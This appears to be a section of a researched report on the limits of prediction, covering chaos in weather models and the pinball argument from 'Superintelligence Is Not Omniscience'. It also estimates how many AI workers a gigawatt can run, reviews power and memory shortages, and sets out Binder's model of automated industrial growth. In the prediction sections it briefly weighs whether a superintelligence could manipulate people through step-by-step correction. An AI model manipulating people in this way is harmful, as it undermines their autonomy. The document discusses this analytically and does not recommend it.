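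They saw a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that predict different lengths of time in a single step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version's errors grew faster and its forecasts stayed useful for two days. But the one-hour version must run 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up, which may explain part of the difference.

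If the real atmosphere behaved like the 24-hour version, forecasts would have no fixed time limit, and measurements a thousand times better would always extend them by the same number of days. The tests don't show that the atmosphere behaves this way. A model can ignore storms and still forecast well for nine days, because Lorenz's limit lies further ahead.

### Forecasts that reach 30 days in hindsight

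Vonich and Hakim report forecast skill well beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, and started it from the reanalysis for a date in 2020. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. They repeated this many times over gradually longer periods.

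For 732 starting times, the error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to fit the next 32 days. By the usual standard, those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they still had some detectable skill on day 33. The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as the normal errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

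Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should let a model follow the real weather for a month. If such a state exists, large weather patterns might be more predictable than Lorenz thought, and storms might affect them only weakly.

This may not lead to longer real forecasts. To find the right starting state for 1 March, the method needs data on March's weather, which a forecaster on 1 March doesn't have. Forecasters could apply the average of all the adjustments in advance, but it reduced errors by only 1–2%, and even that test used the same year the average came from.

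The adjustments also make up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap may be because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted information.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model instead of the starting state. This reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, so we can't tell from a close fit to later weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Adjusting the model separately for each day raised the reduction to 87%, but that much freedom makes it easier to fit chance features of one particular fortnight. Vonich and Hakim write that this result makes their earlier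 conclusion about a longer natural limit less certain.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, found that small changes to the starting state can push a learned model towards a forecast of an attacker's choosing. Similar changes could also push such a model towards the weather that actually happened, for reasons unrelated to the real atmosphere. A convincing test would be to adjust the starting state using only observations from on or before that date, then check whether the model forecasts the following month better than existing methods can.

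### "Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience"

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply chaos theory to AI in general. They argue that a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory, but still bound by the laws of physics, could not measure a chaotic system perfectly, so its forecasts would fail after a limited time. They conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in such systems, because it is hard to plan around events that nobody can predict.

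Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Three round disks stand in a triangle at the top of a frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them. Two balls that arrive at a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, hit its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart, where L is the gap and R the radius of a disk. After N bounces,

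distance apart ≥ (2L/R)^N × d

With a gap of 5 cm between disks of radius 2 cm, the distance between the two balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than a disk's radius. One ball may then hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would allow about six predictable bounces, so making it 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the number.

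Heninger uses quantum mechanics to argue that atomic precision is the absolute limit. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. A full quantum calculation wouldn't help, because it gives only the probabilities of finding the ball in different places, and after about 12 bounces the ball could be anywhere on the table.

The uncertainty principle is much less strict for something as heavy as a pinball, allowing a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres for a standard 80-gram ball. That would be enough to predict about 22 bounces. Atomic precision is closer to a practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Heninger's argument still holds, because a ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten bounces.

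Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly how a person would respond to what it said, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They say nobody yet knows whether it does.

### Succeeding without predicting

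Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute its implications. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on what can't be predicted. Heninger's own account of professional pinball supports this. Good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that reliably return it, so they rarely need to know how it would bounce between the disks. Prediction still matters where no such plan exists, such as when a city must decide today whether to evacuate and needs to know where a storm will go.

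Another way is to keep correcting the ball's path. If a device could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce and then shrink again. The ball could keep bouncing for as long as the device worked, even with measurements a million times coarser than the width of an atom. A long reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the same forum gives fusion reactors as a real example. The hot gas inside them is so unstable that it would otherwise escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place without being especially sophisticated.

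The same reply argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. Faster thinking helps directly here, as long as sensors and motors can keep up. AI could easily be fast enough for weather control, but nobody has a machine strong enough to hold a hurricane on course.

Some critics suggest that small pushes would be enough, because a chaotic system amplifies them. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes simulations in which small, well-placed changes to the starting state strongly affected the forecast track of Typhoon Chanthu, in both a learned and a physics-based model. If differences double every two days, the effect of a push grows about a thousandfold in 20 days.

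But every unnoticed gust grows in the same way as a deliberate push. Someone who pushes 20 days ahead can't know that the push will help unless it is larger than everything they failed to measure. They need much less foresight if they can keep measuring and pushing. One commenter on LessWrong adds that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it.

Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day next July, but engineers can estimate how often a river will flood and design a dam accordingly. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems and expect that a superintelligence could predict these averages better than people can. They warn that in more complicated systems the averages can also change unpredictably.

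These replies don't remove the limit on prediction, but they weaken the argument that poor prediction leads to poor results. The limit matters less when a task has a safe plan, a chance to correct mistakes or a useful average. Another commenter notes that an AI could be far from all-knowing and still be far more capable than people.

### Predicting lives and events

Predictions about people are often poor too, though chaos may not be the reason. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. They gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information per family, covering the child's first nine years. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

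The organisers compared each entry with a baseline that predicted the average for every family. The best entries reduced the squared error by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, and by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning methods did barely better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family.

This result doesn't show that lives are chaotic. Showing that would require evidence that nearly identical starting points lead to outcomes that grow further apart. No two families are nearly identical, and the survey recorded far too little detail about each one to tell. Several other explanations fit the result equally well.

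| Why a prediction about people may fail | What could improve it |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded what mattered, such as help from a neighbour | Recording it |
| There are too few past cases for so many possible causes | More families, or a better theory |
| Something happens after the forecast, such as a factory closing | Forecasting that event, or updating afterwards |
| People react to the forecast | Allowing for their reaction, which may be hard |
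| Tiny differences grow exponentially | Finer measurement, with quickly shrinking returns |

The small number of families was a serious problem in the Challenge, because the teams had several times as many pieces of information about each family as there were families. More data or a better method could reduce most of these problems, but if chaos were the limit, predictions could improve much less. The entries also predate today's large language models, so they are weak evidence about what current AI could do with the same records.

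Small causes sometimes have enormous effects in society. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes, so a rainstorm over certain towns might have changed the result. But most elections aren't that close, and small changes in brain activity today won't stop most people from going to work tomorrow. A persuader also doesn't need to predict every thought, because they can start with a rough guess and correct it as the other person responds, as salespeople and fraudsters already do.

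Forecasting tournaments test predictions about public events, such as elections, wars and prices. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The best AI model scored 0.101, and the institute extrapolated that AI would catch up around late 2026. An AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025.

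Matching the best human forecasters would not show how much better forecasts could get. If AI forecasters do much better than superforecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to think that trained people are already close to the limit in fields such as election forecasting. If the AI scores level off instead, the cause could be chance, chaos or unpublished facts. Researchers could partly determine which by giving the same systems better information and seeing whether their forecasts improve.

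## Electricity, chips and memory for running AI

A learned weather model uses so little electricity that power supply hardly limits it. The language models behind AI workers use far more, because they perform hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations for every word they produce. The number of these workers that can run at once depends on how many chips companies can buy and how much electricity reaches those chips.

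### Workers per gigawatt

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The number of AI workers it could support is

workers per gigawatt = chips per gigawatt × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per human workday

The usual unit for counting chips is the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add about a tenth at an efficient site, which brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts. A gigawatt can therefore run about 700,000 of these chips.

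Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* supplies the other two inputs. It estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running its models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Working from the chips, it gets 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and working from about four billion ChatGPT messages a day, it gets 20 trillion. Dividing 19 trillion by 480,000 gives about 40 million tokens per chip per day, so a gigawatt would produce about 28 trillion tokens a day.

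The hardest input to estimate is how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a workday. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent AI workers for OpenAI, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, suggests a benchmark from the low millions to the low tens of millions.

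| Tokens per human workday | Workers per gigawatt | Power per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 120 million | 9 watts |
| 800,000 (low end of METR's tasks) | 35 million | 29 watts |
| 2.7 million (Epoch AI's median) | 10 million | 100 watts |
| 8 million (high end of METR's tasks) | 3.5 million | 290 watts |
| 30 million (low tens of millions) | 0.9 million | 1,100 watts |

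The middle estimate of 100 watts is about what a human body uses at rest. The estimate varies more than a hundredfold with the number of tokens per workday, far more than with any other input. Newer chips do nearly twice as much computing per watt as the H100, so the power figure could be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's ranges for the computing needed per token and for how fully OpenAI uses its chips each span a factor of six.

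Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do. A chip that runs all day would do the work of six people, and a gigawatt the work of about four million. This agrees reasonably well with the table, but it also relies on METR's tests. Epoch AI mentions a very different method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. That gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, or 150,000 per gigawatt.

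These figures apply only to work that AI can do, and ten million AI workers could not replace ten million employees today. A task that fails after a million tokens uses as much power as one that succeeds after a million. Longer projects may also take more tokens per hour of human work than the short tasks behind the estimate, because an AI has to reread its notes and earlier results.

To match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, AI would need about 30 gigawatts at the top of the table, 350 in the middle and 3,800 at the bottom. The world now uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Disagreement over whether power will run short may therefore come mainly from different estimates of how many tokens a day's work takes.

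### Many workers or fast ones

The table shows the number of workers but not how fast each one thinks. Memory speed limits this, because a chip has to read the parts of the model it needs from memory to produce each token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion numbers for each token and stores each number in one byte. Eight H100s working together can read about 27 trillion bytes per second, enough to read those numbers about 270 times. A single copy of the model can therefore produce at most about 270 tokens a second, which is about 32 times the speed of human thought.

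A copy that needs 2.7 million tokens for a day's work would take almost three hours at that speed, so it would finish only about three times as fast as a person. It could go faster if it shared the work with other copies, or if a smaller model drafted several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

Running each copy faster also reduces the chips' total output. Once a chip has read the model's weights from memory, it can use them to produce the next token for many copies at once, so companies normally run copies in batches. At the average rate in Epoch AI's estimate, eight chips produce about 3,700 tokens a second in total. If they ran a single copy as fast as possible, they would produce about a fourteenth of that. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between running many copies and running fast ones, unless it can get faster memory.

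### Supply in late 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raises the 2030 figure to 1,000, or about 3% of world demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) gives the same outlook in terms of capacity, with the world's 120 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds doubling by the end of the decade and three quarters of the new capacity serving AI.

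The IEA also tracks 93 large sites built for AI, whose combined estimated capacity grew from under two gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. The largest AI data centre in operation that month was Elon Musk's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. By the middle estimate above, Colossus 2 could run the equivalent of nine or ten million workers if it were used only to run models. But companies also need chips for training and experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 44% of its chips to run models.

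| What is scarce | Wait | Kind of limit | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | Construction lag | New factories, which take about two years to start up |
| Gas turbines | About five years | Construction lag | About 2031 for a turbine ordered now |
| Transformers | Two to three years | Construction lag | 2028 or 2029 for one ordered now |
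| Grid connections | Five to ten years in many places | Permission and construction | Faster approvals, then new lines and substations |
| Permission to switch on large sites in Texas | Paused since August 2026 | Permission | A political decision, with no fixed date |

The waiting times come from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). In *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, the Italian magazine Panorama gives a longer wait for transformers of two to four years, up from six to 12 months in the past, but the source of its figures is unclear. No law of physics causes these shortages, but even if officials approved every request immediately, factories would still have to make the turbines and crews would still have to put up the lines.

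Memory is currently the tightest limit on new AI servers. A leading system of AI chips had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. According to analysts cited by the IEA, current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. The 90 gigawatts of AI capacity that the IEA expects by 2030 would require about 22 gigawatts a year, which leaves little slack.

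Chip factories also need helium for cooling and preventing contamination, and nothing else works as well for the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Chipmakers have since relied on stockpiles and other suppliers. A helium shortage could stop production even at existing chip factories.

Some developers build their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA calculates that such a site has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce, so the agency doubts that building a power station is always faster than waiting for the grid.

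Another option is to use power when others don't need it. Grids are built for their busiest hours and have capacity to spare for much of the rest of the year. The IEA suggests that operators could connect data centres sooner if the centres agreed to cut their use at busy times. This would suit work that can pause for a few hours, such as searching for a proof, but not urgent work such as helping a surgeon during an operation.

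### The Texas pause

By August 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 1,800 large projects that would together need more than 474 gigawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The most Texas has ever used at once is a little over 90 gigawatts. About 90% of the projects were data centres, and developers will never build many of them.

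On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on and suspended its first joint study of large projects. The state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

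The environmental agency began issuing permits again by 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres, so the pause may outlast the audit.

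A governor can end a pause in a day, but the grid still could not serve every project in the queue. In its September review, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier. These alone would need 66 gigawatts, almost three quarters of the state's record demand. Texas would have to build power stations and lines for most of them.

### Falling costs and rising demand

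Better software gets more work out of the same chips, but estimates of how quickly software improves differ widely. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure, a halving every 4.5months, or 6.3 times a year.

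Prices have fallen faster. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress*, a paper published that year by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, put the fall at only about five to ten times a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, it estimated the gain from better software at about three times a year. The IEA says that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

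These figures measure different things, so they don't all conflict. A price can fall without better software if chips improve or a seller accepts a smaller profit. Developers may also train a small, cheap model to do well on a popular test without making it equally good at other work. The threefold estimate is therefore a safer guide to how far software alone can stretch a fixed supply of chips, while the IEA's tenfold figure covers software and hardware together.

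If software improved at the lower rate, threefold a year, the same chips could do 243 times as much work of a given quality after five years, about when a turbine ordered today would arrive. At tenfold a year, they could do 100,000 times as much. The IEA expects the electricity supply to data centres only to double over a similar period. Nobody knows whether either rate will last five years, but two more years at the lower one would add more capacity than the expected doubling of power.

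Total demand can rise even as AI becomes more efficient, because people use more of what becomes cheaper. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led to more coal use. Suppose a company asks an AI 100 simple questions a day, each using one unit of energy. A year later, each question uses a tenth of a unit, and the company replaces ten of its daily questions with AI agent tasks that use 50 units each. Its daily energy use rises from 100 units to 509.

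IEA figures are consistent with this. A request that involves agents, reasoning or video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the energy needed per task fell tenfold over the same period, these data centres did roughly 15 times as much work, although some of the electricity went into training models.

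The number of workers per gigawatt should therefore rise quickly for any fixed level of ability, such as GPT-5's. It may rise slowly, or even fall, for the best model available at the time, because developers keep using efficiency gains to run larger models and longer reasoning. These gains would therefore help a hospital that needs a known task done cheaply more than a laboratory that wants the most capable AI researcher it can get.

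### How much better chips can get

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Before someone erases a bit, it can be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in both cases. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that the lost difference has to go somewhere, and that it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

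Each low-precision operation on a current chip takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). That is over 30 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but this ratio overstates the gap because one operation erases several bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of the other three input pairs produced it.

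Multiplying two eight-bit numbers and keeping an eight-bit result reduces 16 bits to eight, so at least eight bits are lost. Forethought assumes a loss of ten bits to account for some intermediate steps. The minimum energy per operation is then about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement.

Ordinary chips will probably fall far short of that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors, could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

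Their limit is so much lower partly because random heat would often flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, so they allow roughly ten to several hundred times as much. Even a very simple four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation, and a practical chip needs more for control. They therefore assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

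A chip also uses energy to charge its kilometres of wire. Charging a centimetre takes about as much energy as it did 10 or 20 years ago, although transistors have shrunk. In the chips that Ho and colleagues describe, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while reading a single bit from the main memory takes about five trillionths. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. This is another reason to run copies in batches, since each number fetched is then used in many calculations.

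The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023. Faster designers might shorten that time, but they would still have to make and test each generation of chips. If memory kept up, the improvement would raise the middle estimate from 10 million workers per gigawatt to about two billion, with software no better than GPT-5's.

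Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to reconstruct every input from the output, so it could in principle use less energy than that minimum. For example, a gate could pass on one input unchanged along with a bit that shows whether the two inputs were the same. But such circuits save energy only if they change their voltages gradually, so each operation takes longer. They would suit many slow AI workers better than a few fast ones.

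### How much better software can get

Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching effective physical limits, so a developer could train an equally capable system with about a trillionth of the computing power. The estimate uses the human brain as a starting point because there is no law for software like Landauer's, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

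Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. In March 2025 it assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, people would learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, so software could improve at least that much. Forethought multiplies this by between 10,000 and 10 billion because software might also surpass the brain's efficiency. People spend little of their lives in focused study, for instance, and evolution had to build brains that fit inside a skull. The estimated room for improvement is therefore between a billionfold and a million-billionfold, with a trillionfold as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

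The first factor depends on a guess about how much computing power it takes to train GPT-6. If the real figure were a hundred times lower, the same reasoning would give a ten-billionfold improvement instead of a trillionfold one. The first factor also depends on counting the brain's operations, which nobody can do reliably. The second factor is mostly judgement and very uncertain, with its low and high estimates differing by a factor of a million. Forethought itself calls the work a rough note. Despite these doubts, a more modest point still holds: the brain learns from far less than current models do, so much better learning is physically possible.

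The estimate also concerns training, whereas the number of workers per gigawatt depends on how much power a trained model needs to run, which may have less room to fall. Even if there is a lot of room for improvement, progress could take many years. A trillionfold improvement would take 25 years at three times a year, or 12 years at ten times a year. Forethought expects that AI could speed this up by improving itself. That depends partly on whether a shortage of chips for experiments slows the research.

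More chips on Earth could add a further factor of about 300,000. Forethought reaches this figure by assuming that AI's share of the world's electricity rises a hundredfold, from between 0.1% and 0.3% in 2025, and that solar power expands the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. There is enough sunlight for that expansion, but it would also require manufacturing enough solar panels.

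## How fast automated industry could expand

Factories can make only so many solar panels, and people have to build and staff every new factory. If AI-controlled robots could do all of that work, they could build factories that make more robots, and industry could expand without more human workers. Its growth would then depend on how quickly robots could use existing machines, buildings and power plants to build more of them.

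In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that physical output could double roughly every year instead of every few decades. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

### Industries that make one another

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

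An economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works.

| Product | Steel needed | Machine time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes of steel | None | One machine for a year |
| 2 new machines | 10 tonnes | One machine for a year |

Suppose this economy has 100 machines. If 50 of them make steel, they produce 500 tonnes a year, which is exactly what the other 50 need to build 100 new machines. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 1 a year. Because new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the number of machines doubles in less than a year:

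doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 years, or about eight months

The economy would grow more slowly with any other split. With 90 machines making steel and ten making machines, it would gain only 20 machines in the first year and have 800 tonnes of steel left over. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for an economy with any number of industries, assuming it reinvests everything it makes.

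One slow industry can hold back all the others. If a machine made two tonnes of steel a year instead of ten, the five tonnes in each new machine would take two and a half years of machine time. Assembling it would take another half a year, so the growth rate would fall to a third and the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years. Even if assembly took no time, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

### What the yearly doubling assumes

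Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind the essay, applies this method to the American tables. He replaces every worker with computing power, plus a robot body for physical work. A body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so at $30 an hour it does $30,000 worth of work in about six weeks. An eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers, close to the roughly 114 implied by the middle estimate of ten million workers per gigawatt.

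With everything else as it was in 2017, the growth rate depends on how many hours the factories run. In the "emergency" column below, they run day and night, as in a war, but stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The other column is a theoretical maximum with no stops. Each row adds a cost or delay to those already included in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at emergency use | Doubling time with no stops |
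|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

The delays in the fourth row average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so an average delay of six months is possible today. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because materials delivered late in construction wait less than those delivered at the start.

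Binder's essay understates how much the cost of robots and computing matters. He writes that making them ten times as expensive would not significantly affect growth, but in his own figures it lengthens the doubling time at emergency use from 11 months to 18, before any of the later costs and delays. That is a significant slowdown, though growth would still be very fast by historical standards.

The calculation also assumes that robots can do all the physical work, which nobody has shown. On the other hand, it includes no new technology, and better methods would speed up growth. It also doesn't require AI to do research. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from economic theory that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

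### Metals and oil

Mining makes up about 1% of American output, so higher mining costs slow growth very little. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first few doublings, as miners turned to poorer ores. That increase, together with a smaller one for iron, lowers the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02.

Copper could become a problem later. Miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5% copper, and in an economy ten times as large they would be digging ore with about 0.15%, according to an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

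Oil would run short much sooner. Building the factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A fast-growing economy would therefore probably have to switch to solar or nuclear electricity, which takes more equipment to produce.

### Why energy holds back growth

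An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Binder calculated payback times for today's energy sources and for an economy run entirely on electricity from solar farms. Both calculations assume emergency use and leave out buildings and equipment that serve only human workers, so they show faster growth than the earlier table.

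| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **0.6 years** | **1.4 years** |

The last row corresponds to maximum growth rates of 1.15 and 0.48 a year. With solar power, electricity is clearly the slowest industry. Its payback time alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 1.1 years.

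Energy limits growth less with present sources. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at 41 days, but that would still allow far faster growth than the whole economy's 1.15 a year. The economy grows more slowly because industries depend on one another, so their costs add up, as they did for steel and machines. Even if energy were free, growth would rise only to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit it.

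### Solar panels built to last a year

The 1.6-year figure is for today's solar farms, whose panels last about 25 years. Binder asks how fast solar power could grow if engineers designed it to reproduce quickly instead. He uses the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy spent building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days, and such panels can at best double in number every seven days.

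His panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. A whole system that sends power 1,000 km and has batteries for the night takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, and cables, converters and pylons account for almost two thirds of that time. At 3,000 km it takes 28 days.

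The panels' short life reduces the system's net output only slightly. A system with a payback time of 10.4 days would need only about 3% of its yearly output to replace itself every year. Durable panels save that 3%, but they contain more material, so their payback time is longer.

Better chemistry could shorten the payback time further, but only to a point. Any process that turns ore into metal needs a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. If every material in the system were made with the minimum energy, the payback time at 1,000 km would be 3.4 days.

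The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build. In an ordinary economy, a factory spreads this energy over decades of production. In a rapidly growing economy most factories are new and have made little so far, so each product has to carry more of the factory's energy. With g as the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

The growth rate, g, can be no higher than 1 ÷ payback time. Both conditions hold when g is about 0.054 a day, which gives a payback time of about 19 days and a doubling time of 13. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to about 16 days. If each link in the supply chain added up to 12 days of transport and waiting, doubling would still take about a month at most.

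Such growth could not last long. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of energy in all forms. If this system supplied all of that and then doubled every 16 days, it would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. At that point, known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out, though engineers could extract iodine from seawater and perhaps design panels without caesium. If the doubling continued, panels would cover all the land on Earth about four and a half months after it began.

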